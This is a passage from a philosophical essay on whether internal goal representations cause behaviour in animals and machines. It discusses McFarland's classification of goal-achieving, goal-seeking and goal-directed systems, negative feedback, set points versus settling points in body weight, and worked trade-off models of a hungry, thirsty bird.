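# Do Goals Control Behaviour? Goal Representations as Causes in Animals and Machines

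## The question and the terms it needs

Biologists, psychologists and engineers often explain what an animal or a machine does by naming its goal. They say, for example, that a salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, or that a missile turns to hit an aircraft. In the strict sense, behaviour is goal-directed when an internal representation of the result guides it. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much behaviour meets that standard.

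A bird walks across a field to a pond and drinks. Calling drinking the bird's goal can mean that the walk ended in drinking, that the purpose of the walk was to drink, or that a representation of drinking in the bird's brain steered the walk. Only the third is a claim about causes inside the bird.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A bird that follows beetles through the grass, comes upon a puddle and drinks has ended its walk by drinking, though the walk was for food. Another bird may set off for the pond with a representation of drinking guiding its walk, meet a fox halfway and never drink. Natural selection may also have favoured walking towards water because birds that did so got to drink, even though nothing in their brains represented drinking. An observer can see how a walk ended. What the walk was for depends on the history of the species or on what the bird has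 learned, and what steered it depends on the mechanisms in the bird's brain.

When we say that a bird went to the pond because it wanted a drink, we seem to be describing the machinery that produces its behaviour. Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* starts from the simplest conjecture of this kind, that an animal wants something and thinks that what it is doing is a way to get it. Bennett argues that facts about what an animal wants and thinks can help explain its behaviour only if they are more than facts about how it behaves.

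### Representation, motivation and control

A representation is a state that stands for something, as a cross on a map stands for a church. Lanz and McFarland (1995), in *On representation, goals and cognition*, add that it needs a user. On their account, information exists whether or not anything uses it, but a representation presupposes design and requires a system that can access the information and use it. For example, the salt concentration of a bird's blood carries information about how much water the bird has lost. A physiologist could use that information, but the concentration represents water loss for the bird only if some part of the bird uses it that way. An explicit representation is a physically identifiable state that carries information and that some part of the system uses as information.

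The term "outcome representation" is narrower. It means an internal state that stands for a result an action could bring about, such as drinking at the pond. The salt signal is not one, even when the brain uses it, because it concerns the bird's present condition rather than a result of something the bird might do.

None of this requires consciousness. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that cognitive scientists routinely attribute "sub-personal" representations to organisms and their subsystems, and treats conscious thought of a goal as a special case. People disagree about what representing a goal requires. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts two approaches to whether an AI system is an agent. On one, representing a goal just means displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, while the other requires real internal representations. If the behavioural reading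 were the only one, the claim that a representation steered the bird would only describe the shape of its path, and there would be no dispute about inner causes.

Motivation covers everything that raises or lowers an agent's tendency to do something now. Thirst, hunger, the heat, the distance to the pond and the hawk overhead are all motivational inputs to the bird's walk, and an expected drink might be another.

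Control is whatever selects the behaviour and corrects it from moment to moment. It makes the bird walk rather than preen, and it steers the bird round a bush. Control can work without any outcome representation. In one imaginary bird, water loss sets off walking and makes glinting surfaces attractive, and the touch of water on the bill triggers drinking. In another, an inner state represents the goal, and the system compares this goal with the actual state of affairs, then alters the actual state to match. Okasha gives a mechanism like this as one way to produce goal-directed behaviour. Both birds get to the pond, and someone watching from the bank might see no difference between them.

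### Why a future drink cannot cause a walk

A teleological description describes behaviour by the end it is supposed to serve. Such descriptions come easily. The philosopher Tugby gives the examples of a falcon whose behaviour is directed towards capturing prey and a kidney whose goal is to moderate the water content of the blood. Tugby also notes that the rise of thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles made it natural to talk about machines in the same way. Duke University's introductory page *Teleology* describes "something magical" about systems that seem to take their guidance from the future, as an acorn seems to be guided by the oak it will become.

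Taken literally, this puts the cause after its effect. The bird walks at noon and drinks at five past, so the drink comes too late to have produced the walk. Even if a later event could cause an earlier one, the outcome sometimes never happens. In Okasha's example, a salmon may swim towards a natal stream that has dried up. It never arrives, so its arrival cannot cause anything.

A representation of the outcome avoids both problems because it exists before the walk begins and can exist whether or not there is still water in the pond. Okasha reports that the philosopher Ernest Nagel recognised this advantage, though he rejected representation as a general account of goal-directedness. On such an account, the agent's intention to bring about the goal causes the action, and the goal itself does not have to cause anything. The biologist Ernst Mayr offered a similar solution but relied on an evolved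 program, chiefly a genetic one, which encodes the goal and exists before the process starts. Okasha is sceptical of the program, since gene expression often depends on triggers in the environment and the genome does not look much like a fixed set of instructions. He thinks an inner representation of the goal state is more promising, provided that it is "causally implicated" in producing the process.

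That proviso matters most because a representation that can cause behaviour may not do so in a particular case. The bird might have a good representation of drinking that contributes nothing to this walk. The representation might also contribute a little, alongside thirst, heat and the hawk, and then it is far from obvious that "the goal guided the walk" is a fair summary.

### Function and goal

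The claim about what the walk was for is also ambiguous, because it could be about a function or a goal. On the standard account, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Pumping blood is the function of hearts because it is why hearts still exist. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, much of the later work on functions refines a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright.

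Anything with a selective history can have a function, but only activities and processes can have goals. Okasha remarks that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. We can also attribute a behaviour's goal to the whole animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions can't always be attributed to the whole animal in this way.

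Where a behaviour has both, one would expect them to coincide. It hardly matters whether we say that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates or that its goal is. Wright argued that they can diverge, and his example was freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day. Their goal, he wrote, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. The function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. He concluded that a function may be a natural concomitant of the goal, or a consequence of it. (Wright's "goal" is looser than an outcome representation. He means the condition that the movement tracks, and nothing in the example requires plankton to represent a light level.)

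Okasha accepts about half of this, and he first corrects the biology. He agrees that light is the main cue for the plankton's movement, but says the advantage they gain is probably something like avoiding predators, since depths with the right light tend to be safer. So a function can merely correlate with the goal. For example, a lamp could in principle give the plankton the light they track in water full of predators.

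He is less persuaded that a function can be a downstream consequence of the goal. Suppose that a behaviour *b* produces the goal *g*, and *g* in turn produces a benefit *c*:

*b → g → c*

If *c* improves the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, then so does *g*, because *g* is how the animal gets *c*. Both qualify as the function of *b*, and choosing between them is partly a matter of convention. For example, the thirsty bird's walk leads to drinking, which restores its water balance and so keeps it alive. A biologist may call either drinking or water balance the function of the walk, and no fact about the bird makes either answer wrong. The correction seems right, and it means that function and goal are clearly distinct only where they lie on different causal paths, as light and safety do for the plankton.

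### The debate of 1989

*Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, edited by Montefiore and Noble (1989), contains the fullest argument over whether any of this vocabulary belongs in science. The book grew out of seminars at Oxford. Its contributors were three scientists and three philosophers, some of whom had been arguing since Charles Taylor published *The Explanation of Behaviour* in 1964. Each wrote an opening statement and then a second chapter in which they could answer the others.

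The ethologist David McFarland questioned whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concepts of goal and intention, because he thought a represented outcome is at most one motivational input among many. The philosopher Alan Montefiore disagreed, arguing that we cannot explain the meaningful use of language without these concepts, and so cannot understand human behaviour without them. Denis Noble, a physiologist, argued that intentions do not cause neural events, although intentionality is responsible for our actions. Shawn Lockery outlined how physiologists might study intentional behaviour. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes asked what kind of explanation people want when they cite a goal. She thought that being a cause, serving to explain and being responsible are not the same thing. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, argued that the study of animal behaviour might inform research in artificial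 intelligence.

In his memoir of the seminars in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), Noble recalls that each side had a scientist and a philosopher, with himself and Montefiore on one side and McFarland and Wilkes on the other. Dennett contributed to the book but did not attend the seminars. Montefiore and Noble explain that McFarland's opening statement comes first in the book because he said boldly what many working scientists probably take for granted. McFarland also wrote the final chapter, "Swan Song of a Phoenix".

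How radical he was is open to interpretation. Okasha takes him to hold that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed, and suggests that he thought so because he did not believe in mental representation at all. Such disbelief is a little hard to reconcile with his 1995 paper with Lanz, which sets out what a representation requires.

The seminar participants looked for a way to sort behaviour into intentional and non-intentional by detailed observation, but Montefiore and Noble report that they "certainly did not find it". The editors also caution that contributors who seem to agree or disagree may be using the same word in different senses, and "goal" is an obvious candidate.

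### Agent, designer and observer

One source of the trouble is that a goal looks different to the agent, the designer and the naive observer, three points of view that Lanz and McFarland distinguish. A simple robot vacuum cleaner, for example, drives straight ahead until its bumper touches something, turns through a random angle, drives on, and heads for its charger when the battery runs low. An observer sees a machine trying to clean the room. The designer did intend it to clean the floor, and chose the turning rule because enough random crossings will cover most of a room. For the robot as agent, the only relevant information is what its control system can use: the state of the bumper and the charge in the battery. Nothing inside it represents a clean floor. McFarland later called this type of machine a goal-seeking system. *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post on his book *Guilty Robots,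 Happy Dogs*, quotes his definition.

If the dust container fills up while the robot keeps running, the observer will think it is still trying to clean but has started to fail. The robot no longer serves the designer's purpose, but nothing inside it has changed, and it has no error to correct. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about an imaginary machine that fires a laser at anything that looks blue, attributes this sort of confusion to the robot's name. The program makes the robot find something blue and shoot it, and the minimising is an interpretation that people have added.

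In the bird's case, the observer sees a thirsty animal going for a drink. The bird has no designer, and natural selection, which comes closest, doesn't plan, so the nearest equivalent to the designer's goal is the function of the walk. The bird, as the agent, may have an outcome representation that steers it, or it may have only a water deficit and an attraction to things that glint.

In an OUPblog post, McFarland described the strong temptation to credit mental abilities to both a robot that helps to separate a lame sheep from the flock and a dog called Border that seeks his cooperation. He noted that we can ask the designer about a robot and rely on language with a child, but we can do neither with an animal.

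## Systems that reach, seek or are directed by a goal

We can investigate what guides an animal by interfering with it or looking inside it, and McFarland's three kinds of system suggest what to look for. According to the summary in *Guilty Robots*, a goal-achieving system can change its behaviour, for example by stopping, once a certain result has occurred. A goal-seeking system tends towards a result because of its design, although nothing inside it represents that result. In a goal-directed system, an internal representation of the result guides the behaviour.

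Electric kettles and mosquitoes are goal-achieving. When the water in a kettle boils, steam heats a metal strip, which bends and cuts the power. A mosquito sucks blood until stretch receptors in its abdomen signal that it is full. Both detect a result without needing to have represented it beforehand. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a short blog post on McFarland's categories, gives a doorbell buzzer and flowers opening in the sun as examples, so very simple systems evidently qualify.

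The robot vacuum cleaner is goal-seeking, and so is a marble that spins round a bowl and comes to rest in the middle. The *Portia* spiders that Okasha describes seem to belong here too. When hunting, they make detours round obstacles that require them to lose sight of their prey. They appear to scan the terrain first, as if planning a route. But in the experiments he cites, the spiders used a rule of thumb in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in their field of view determined which way they moved at each moment. This took them to their prey by the most direct route. If the rule fully explains their behaviour, nothing in the spiders represents the route or the capture.

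*Goal attaining systems* classifies a thermostat as goal-directed. Its setting, say 20 degrees, is a physical state that exists before the room is warm, and the device compares the temperature with it. This is a minimal representation. *The Road to Wanting* points out that a thermostat does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. A rat can do more. If a rat has learned to find water in a maze, and soon stops going to the old place after the experimenter moves the water, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal representation rather than a habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives this example, and describes the way goals combine with knowledge of the world as "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior"; a thermostat has no such knowledge.

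One test for a goal-achieving system is to fake the signal that the result has been reached. Steam blown at the kettle's metal strip turns the power off even if the water is cold. Blocking the signal makes the behaviour continue, so a mosquito with a severed nerve cord keeps drinking, sometimes until it bursts. The vacuum cleaner, by contrast, drives around in the same way whether the room is clean or dirty.

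A goal-directed system should have a part that works like the thermostat's dial. Changing only that part's value should make the system head for a different result. If we turn the dial to 23 degrees, the room warms to 23. We can alter the vacuum cleaner's turning angle and make it clean badly, but none of its settings represents a clean floor. To make the marble come to rest somewhere else, we would have to reshape the bowl.

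The kinds are easy to confuse because they overlap. A thermostat is goal-directed, but it is also goal-achieving because it switches the heating off when the room is warm. Holding a match under its sensor would show only that it detects warmth. To find the dial that sets the temperature, someone has to open the case or at least turn the knob.

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compared two small neural networks that had evolved in the same simple environment. Signals ran in only one direction through one network, while the other contained a set of elements that constrained each other. The two were equally fit, but by Albantakis's analysis only the second, integrated network formed a causally autonomous entity. She concludes that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is rather than on what it does. Her criterion is integration rather than representation,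 and one may doubt that it is the right one. Even so, the two networks performed equally well with different machinery, so performance alone doesn't reveal how a system works.

### Error and negative feedback

The idea that a machine could have a purpose of its own owes a lot to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to separate purpose from the idea of causes that come after their effects. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

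Rosenblueth and his co-authors classified behaviour by its inputs and outputs and deliberately ignored the system's internals. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose.

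In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls behaviour so as to shrink that gap. If a machine steering towards a lamp points 10 degrees too far left and always turns by half its error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. Too strong a correction makes the error grow. If the machine turns by two and a half times its error, it swings from 10 degrees left to 15 degrees right, then to 22.5 degrees left, and misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

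Some purposeful behaviour is not guided by feedback from moment to moment. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is probably too fast for the snake to correct by sight. An amoeba does follow its source continuously, but it shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The paper is not quite consistent about the snake, because it divides purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback and then suggests that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback. Perhaps the second claim means only that the snake must see the frog at some point, even if only before it strikes.

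A more serious difficulty for the question of inner causes is that the paper's definitions do not require the system to store anything, including the goal. By "signals from the goal", the paper means signals from the target. It defines the error as the difference between the object's state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and an observer does the interpreting. A machine with two light sensors could steer towards a lamp by turning to whichever side is brighter. It would have negative feedback and an error, but no part of it would represent arriving at the lamp. On McFarland's terms, it would be goal-seeking.

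A stored reference value is a further ingredient. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains it with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses "set" at 65 miles per hour, an electrical signal comes to represent that speed. A sensor measures the actual speed, say 70, and a comparator takes the difference:

*error = reference − measured speed = 65 − 70 = −5*

The throttle then cuts the fuel until the error is close to zero. The system needs no information about hills, headwinds or a trailer, because it responds only to their effect on speed.

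The driver sets the reference value in a cruise control. The chapter argues that in people and other organisms this value must come from inside, because nobody else can reach in and set it. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may speed up to annoy the passenger. The argument is reasonable for people, but it assumes that organisms have reference values.

### Plasticity and persistence

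Ernest Nagel, the philosopher who rejected representation as a general account of goal-directedness, wanted criteria that an outside observer could apply. He and Mayr both used "goal-directed" more broadly than McFarland did, to cover growth and bodily regulation as well as behaviour. According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection to Mayr's evolved program was that we can't observe it, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Nagel also noted that the knee reflex is programmed, but nobody considers it goal-directed.

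Nagel proposed two main criteria. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps to its course despite disturbances, because internal adjustments compensate for them. His example was how the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Plasticity is easy to overlook if an experiment records only results. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* remarks, the apparatus in a Skinner box counts a rat's lever presses but does not record how the rat gets to the lever or which paw it uses.

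A marble in a bowl meets both criteria. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it comes back if someone flicks it away. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls this sort of trouble the equilibrium problem, and contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Nagel's remedy was a third condition, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the compensating response must not follow from the disturbance by simple physical law. In a heated house, we can cut the wire between the thermostat and the furnace, after which the room still cools but the furnace no longer responds. We can't separate the marble's response from the disturbance in this way, because the slope it climbs when we push it also brings it back. The condition does seem to capture a real difference, but whether a response is separable depends on how the system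 works, and Nagel had hoped to rely on behaviour alone.

The thermostat does better, because it brings the room to 20 degrees from 10 or from 15 and runs the furnace for longer if someone opens a window. Its plasticity is limited, since it can do only one thing. Its goal is also unclear. *The Road to Wanting* considers a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67 degrees Fahrenheit, so that it keeps running the heater however hot the room gets. While the thermometer works, the air temperature and the reading change together, and an observer can't tell which of them the thermostat is regulating. Once the thermometer sticks, the observer can see that the thermostat responds to the reading rather than the air temperature.

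The salmon whose home stream has dried up raises the opposite problem. It may swim round rocks and against the current, so it looks both plastic and persistent, but it never reaches its supposed goal, and the stream cannot send it any signals. A defender of Nagel could reply that the salmon would have arrived if there had been water. Okasha accepts that such hypothetical cases may help, but thinks it better to abandon "the behaviorist pretence" and appeal directly to what is inside the system.

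Mayr had done that with his evolved program. He added that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint, and that feedback only makes it more precise. The marble has no program, so it doesn't count as goal-directed. The salmon does, because it still has its program even if the stream is gone. Okasha also defends Mayr against Nagel's complaint about what we can observe. How we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed, just as people could recognise gold long before they knew about atomic numbers. The weakness in Mayr's account is the program itself, for the reasons about gene expression already given.

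Human behaviour is also a problem for Nagel's account. Some people pursue a goal briefly and then turn to something else. When an action fails, they may look for other means or give up. Okasha infers that we count such behaviour as goal-directed because of the representation behind it, not because it resembles temperature regulation. That seems right for people, but it doesn't follow that regulation in animals involves a representation of its endpoint.

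### Set points and settling points

Many physiologists have assumed that animals regulate themselves towards a goal. Satinoff's *A Reevaluation of the Concept of the Homeostatic Organization of Temperature Regulation* describes the traditional view of behaviours such as feeding and drinking, in which an animal acts to reduce a deficit, with the goal of reaching some ideal state. Engineers would call this ideal state a set point, a stored reference value that a controller compares with the present state. But a quantity can also hold steady at a settling point, where opposing processes balance without any stored value.

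Body weight is a useful example because simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that an animal eats 100 units of energy a day and uses up twice its body weight, *W*. Its weight is steady when intake equals expenditure:

*100 = 2W, so W = 50*

The number 50 is not stored anywhere. It follows from the intake and the rate at which a body of that size uses energy. If intake rises to 120, and every 10 units of surplus add one unit of weight, the surplus on the first day is 20 and weight goes up to 52. The heavier body uses 104, so the next day's surplus is 16 and weight reaches 53.6. By the tenth day it is about 58.9, and it levels off at 60, where expenditure is also 120.

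Another animal has a controller that stores the value 50. Each day that the animal's weight is above 50, the controller raises the amount of extra energy the body burns. It can stop adjusting only when the weight is 50. At an intake of 120, this animal ends up burning an extra 20 units a day, and its weight returns to 50.

With intake steady at 100, both animals stay at a weight of 50. A short fast doesn't distinguish them either. If each drops to 45 and then resumes its normal meals, the animal without a controller uses only 90 units a day and the surplus brings it back to 50, so both look regulated. Telling them apart takes a lasting change in intake, which moves the animal without a controller to 60 while the other returns to 50.

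Real controllers may be less thorough, which makes the test less decisive. Suppose that the controller burns an extra two units for each unit of weight above 50 and does nothing more if the error lasts. At an intake of 120 the balance is then:

*120 = 2W + 2(W − 50), so W = 55*

This animal stores the value 50, but its weight stays at 55. An animal that stores nothing and whose expenditure happens to be 4*W* − 100 would have the same records of intake and weight, because the two animals' formulas are equivalent.

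A full return to 50 is not conclusive evidence of a stored target either. Weight could also return to 50 if fat released a hormone in proportion to body weight, the body cleared the hormone at a constant rate, and the hormone raised expenditure. The hormone level would stop changing only when release matched clearance, which might happen at exactly 50. Nothing reads the clearance rate or compares it with a measurement of weight, so it is hard to see why it would count as a stored 50 on Lanz and McFarland's view that a representation needs a user. Investigators would have to look for a stored value inside the animal, or change it and see whether weight follows.

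Obesity researchers have argued for decades about which model fits real bodies. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* compares the set-point model to a cruise control and contrasts it with one in which weight settles according to diet, lifestyle and constitution. In *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) found no consensus and described a compromise, the "dual intervention point" model, which has two set points and a settling point between them. If the limits in the imaginary animal were 45 and 65, its weight would move freely to 60 at an intake of 120, and a controller would resist only when the weight approached 65. Müller and colleagues found no consistent evidence of biological control in large observational studies of people, and they suggest that environment and culture may override it if it exists.

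Some of the evidence for a set point fits a settling point just as well. *Progression to Obesity* reports that an individual's weight typically varies by only 0.5 per cent over six to ten weeks, and takes this as a sign of a "set point" (or settling point), but stability alone can't distinguish the two. *Obesity*, a 2025 review, argues that the body must regulate its weight, because otherwise one extra slice of bread a day would add 20 kilograms in ten years, which contradicts clinical experience. That calculation is right only if expenditure stays the same as weight rises. The imaginary animal without a controller ate an extra 20 units every day for the rest of its life and gained only 10 units of weight.

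The same review cites something more relevant, an epigenetic memory in fat tissue that triggers metabolic changes to resist a change in weight after someone has lost weight. This memory is at least a candidate for a stored state. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* reports that researchers think the hypothalamus encodes the set point, but that the set point may rise after long overfeeding. A set point that rises whenever weight does is hard to distinguish from a settling point unless someone finds the physical state and shows that it functions as a reference.

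### Goals without a stored representation

If so much regulation can do without a stored value, perhaps a goal needn't be one either. One option is to distinguish explicit from implicit goal-directedness. Explicit goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal state, as in McFarland's definition. Implicit goal-directedness depends only on causes and dynamics. A behaviour is implicitly directed at a result if the system's responses bring that result about across a range of starting conditions and disturbances.

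A clockwork chick and a real one may peck at a grain in the same way. If we move the grain slightly to the left, the clockwork chick pecks at the bare table while the real chick adjusts. This shows that the real chick's pecking is implicitly directed at the grain, even if we know nothing about its brain. The main advantage of this approach is that a biologist can describe what an amoeba's movement converges on before anyone has found the mechanism, and can keep that separate from what the movement evolved to do.

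The drawback is that implicit goals explain less. Saying that the chick's pecking converges on the grain describes a pattern, but something in the chick causes the movement, and it may or may not be a representation. The notion also fits badly with impossible goals. A person can spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but the work wouldn't converge on one under any conditions, so it seems that only an explicit representation could make that the goal.

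In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) try to go further without requiring a stored goal. They begin with the attractor, a state towards which a system tends to evolve from a range of starting points, like the bottom of the marble's bowl. But they recognise that being an attractor isn't enough to make a state a goal. If a system's goal were whatever state it ends up in, the system could never fail to reach it, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Also, people usually stop pursuing a goal once they have achieved it, whereas the bottom of the bowl goes on attracting the marble.

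So they treat goals as transient attractors in a landscape that the agent's own activity reshapes. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, which sags under the ball and alters its path. On this view, a goal is a constraint, a feature of the whole landscape that makes some movements more likely than others, rather than an event that pushes the agent. They add that the agent is not the ball, because agency includes shaping the blanket.

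They then set conditions on how the behaviour must begin, continue and end. It must start in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while walking was not walking towards it, although bending down to pick it up is goal-directed. While the behaviour lasts, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. After success, it should move on to another activity. After failure, it should adjust, try something else or abandon the goal in a way that makes sense given its other goals. A washing machine that repeats the same cycle endlessly because of a fault does none of these things.

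The account deals with the marble, which does not move on to anything else when it reaches the bottom. It also allows for mistakes. In a well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant aged 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B in full view, and after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is still after the toy, but its practised movements no longer fit that goal. They cite findings that infants do better if they can stand up for the B trials, and that they don't reliably make the error when they only have to look. It is hard to see why standing up would help if the infant simply remembered the wrong place. This is decent evidence that habits of movement contribute to the error, but it doesn't show that the infant has no representation of the toy.

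Unreachable goals remain the hardest case. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground ruined by climate change, and an aspiring musician who trains to perform in a concert hall that no longer exists. They hold that the attractor can go on shaping behaviour because it is a structure in the relation between agent and environment. This is plausible for the bird, since the stars and coastlines it navigates by are still there. But the musician's hall is gone, so presumably something in the musician stands for it and keeps years of practice directed at that hall rather than another. Barandiaran and Rama write that the whole course of an action must be "implied" at each moment, and they allow that cognitivists might build this in as representations of future states.

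Their account also excludes machines. On their view, goals belong to an organism whose habits sustain one another, so a robot that halts after finishing a task may be indifferent to having finished it, and a thermostat would have no goals. McFarland's scheme, by contrast, lets us ask the same question of a thermostat and a rat. In their own example, a drinker who wants a ginger ale, but wouldn't do just anything to get one, is already weighing several needs at once. But calling the goal a constraint on the landscape doesn't settle how much of the landscape's shape is due to the ginger ale.

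## The argument from trade-offs

On McFarland's view, the ginger ale is only one of many influences on what a person does. Someone who wants a ginger ale may also be tired, short of money and comfortable in a chair, and each of these affects whether they get up. Animals also have several needs and can rarely serve two at once, so they have to make trade-offs, weighing the benefits and drawbacks of all the available activities against each other. McFarland thought that if animals choose this way, a represented outcome cannot control what they do.

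One way to reconstruct his argument is as five premises, in wording that is not his own:

1. In goal-directed control, a representation of the end state guides the action while it is under way.
2. An efficient agent with several needs weighs all gains, costs and risks at every moment.
3. In that weighing, a represented outcome supplies only one term.
4. A term that others can outweigh at any moment does not guide the action.
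5. Animals, and robots that have to survive, are efficient in this way.

If all five premises are true, animal behaviour is not goal-directed. Animals could still represent outcomes. If a neuroscientist found a state in a bird's brain that stood for a drink at the pond, McFarland could agree that the state existed and affected the bird, but still deny that it guided the walk. The title of his chapter *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people* (1995) suggests the alternative he had in mind, an agent that takes the best opportunity open to it. Montefiore and Noble mention that some contributors to the 1989 debate found his views "rather extreme". Most of the premises are fairly ordinary, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on the fourth.

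The first premise works as a demanding definition. Okasha defines goal-directed behaviour in animals, roughly, as behaviour that results from having a mental representation of a goal. A bird would meet that definition if a representation of drinking set it walking and then played no further part, but the first premise requires the representation to go on steering. A representation that only set the bird walking would be more like a starting pistol, which sets off a race without guiding the runners, than like the dial of a thermostat, which affects the heating for as long as the device runs. The stricter requirement therefore seems reasonable, though someone might complain that it makes it too easy to deny that animals have goals.

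### A common scale of value

The second premise is about what efficient choice involves. Suppose that a bird can eat in an open field, drink at a shaded pond or rest in a hedge. Eating in the field provides energy, but it takes time, exposes the bird to a hawk and means forgoing the benefits of drinking or resting. Spurrett argues in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) that choosing well is difficult because the benefits and drawbacks come in so many kinds and keep changing. A drink is worth more on a hot day, and the field gets more dangerous when the hawk returns.

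The bird therefore needs some way to compare a meal with a drink, and both with a risk of being killed. Spurrett proposes that many animals have preferences, by which he means internal states that represent the values of their available actions. These values can't be measured in calories, because an animal may be shorter of water or time than of energy. Citing a 1993 book McFarland co-wrote, Spurrett remarks that people who aren't poor are more likely to run short of time than money when they buy groceries. So the scale has to be more abstract than any of the things it compares. Economists call such a quantity utility, and researchers on animal choice often call it a common currency.

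An animal could avoid these comparisons by ranking its needs in a fixed order, so that it always drank before eating if it was thirsty at all. Spurrett objects that such an animal would miss good opportunities. For example, a starving bird that was slightly thirsty would pass over a meal for a sip of water.

Some experiments suggest that animals do use a common scale. In 1996, Shizgal and Conover reported on rats that chose between a sugar solution and rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Spurrett, the rats took account of what they lost by choosing one reward over the other, even when one option combined the two. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the utility of all the competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Spurrett defends the weaker claim that values on a common scale are one good way to choose efficiently, and leaves open whether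 they are the only way.

Preferences of this kind needn't represent goals. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys earned juice by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Before each choice, the activity of neurons involved in eye movements varied with the return that the monkey could expect from each movement. A value attached to each movement is enough to make this choice, so those neurons don't have to represent the juice. If that is right, the third premise gives outcome representations a larger role than they need to have. An expected drink may be one of the things an animal weighs, but the animal could also choose using the values alone.

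### A hungry and thirsty bird

McFarland and his colleagues modelled an animal's needs as a point in a space with one axis for each need, an approach that he and Alasdair Houston set out in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981). A bird with hunger 6 and thirst 5 is at (6, 5). A meal moves it to (5, 5), and a drink then moves it to (5, 4). At (0, 0) it needs nothing. If a biologist can say how bad it is to be at each point, they can work out the best route to (0, 0). The biologist uses that end point to find the route, but the model doesn't require the bird to represent it.

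Suppose that each meal or drink takes one step and removes one unit of the deficit, and that the cost of a step depends on the deficits at its start:

*cost of a step = hunger² + thirst²*

The penalty for the first step is 36 + 25 = 61. Squaring makes large deficits count disproportionately, so a hunger of 6 adds four times as much to the penalty as a hunger of 3.

One bird eats until it is full and then drinks. Its eating steps cost 61, 50, 41, 34, 29 and 26, which stay high because it is still very thirsty. Its drinking steps cost 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, for a total of 296. Another bird always reduces the larger deficit, and eats when the two are equal. It eats twice, then alternates between drinking and eating until both deficits are gone. Its total cost is 256, the lowest possible for any order of meals and drinks.

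Serving the larger deficit works because of how the squares behave. Reducing a deficit of *x* by one unit lowers the cost of the next step by:

*x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1*

At the start, a meal is worth 11 and a drink is worth 9. Suppose a hawk appears over the field, and the risk lowers the value of a meal by 3, to 8. The bird now drinks instead, although its hunger and any representation it has of a full stomach are the same as before. This is the situation the third premise describes.

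Sticking to one activity can be better once we count the time and energy it takes to walk between the field and the pond. The first bird switches activity once, and the second switches nine times. If each switch adds *c* to a bird's total, the totals are 296 + *c* and 256 + 9*c*, which are equal when *c* is 5. When *c* is higher, the first bird has the lower total and so does better. An Open University programme similarly explains the choice between food and drink first by the disadvantages of alternating at different rates, and only then by the activity of neurons.

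Neither bird has the best possible strategy when switching takes a lot of time or energy. A third type of bird starts with whichever need is greater and switches only when it has satisfied that need or the other need is greater by a certain margin.

| Margin before the bird switches | What the bird does | Cost of deficits | Switches | Total if a switch costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 meals, 2 drinks, 2 meals, 2 drinks, 2 meals, 1 drink | 256 | 5 | 306 |
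| 2 | 3 meals, 4 drinks, 3 meals, 1 drink | 260 | 3 | 290 |
| 3 | 4 meals, 5 drinks, 2 meals | 266 | 2 | 286 |
| 5 | 6 meals, 5 drinks | 296 | 1 | 306 |

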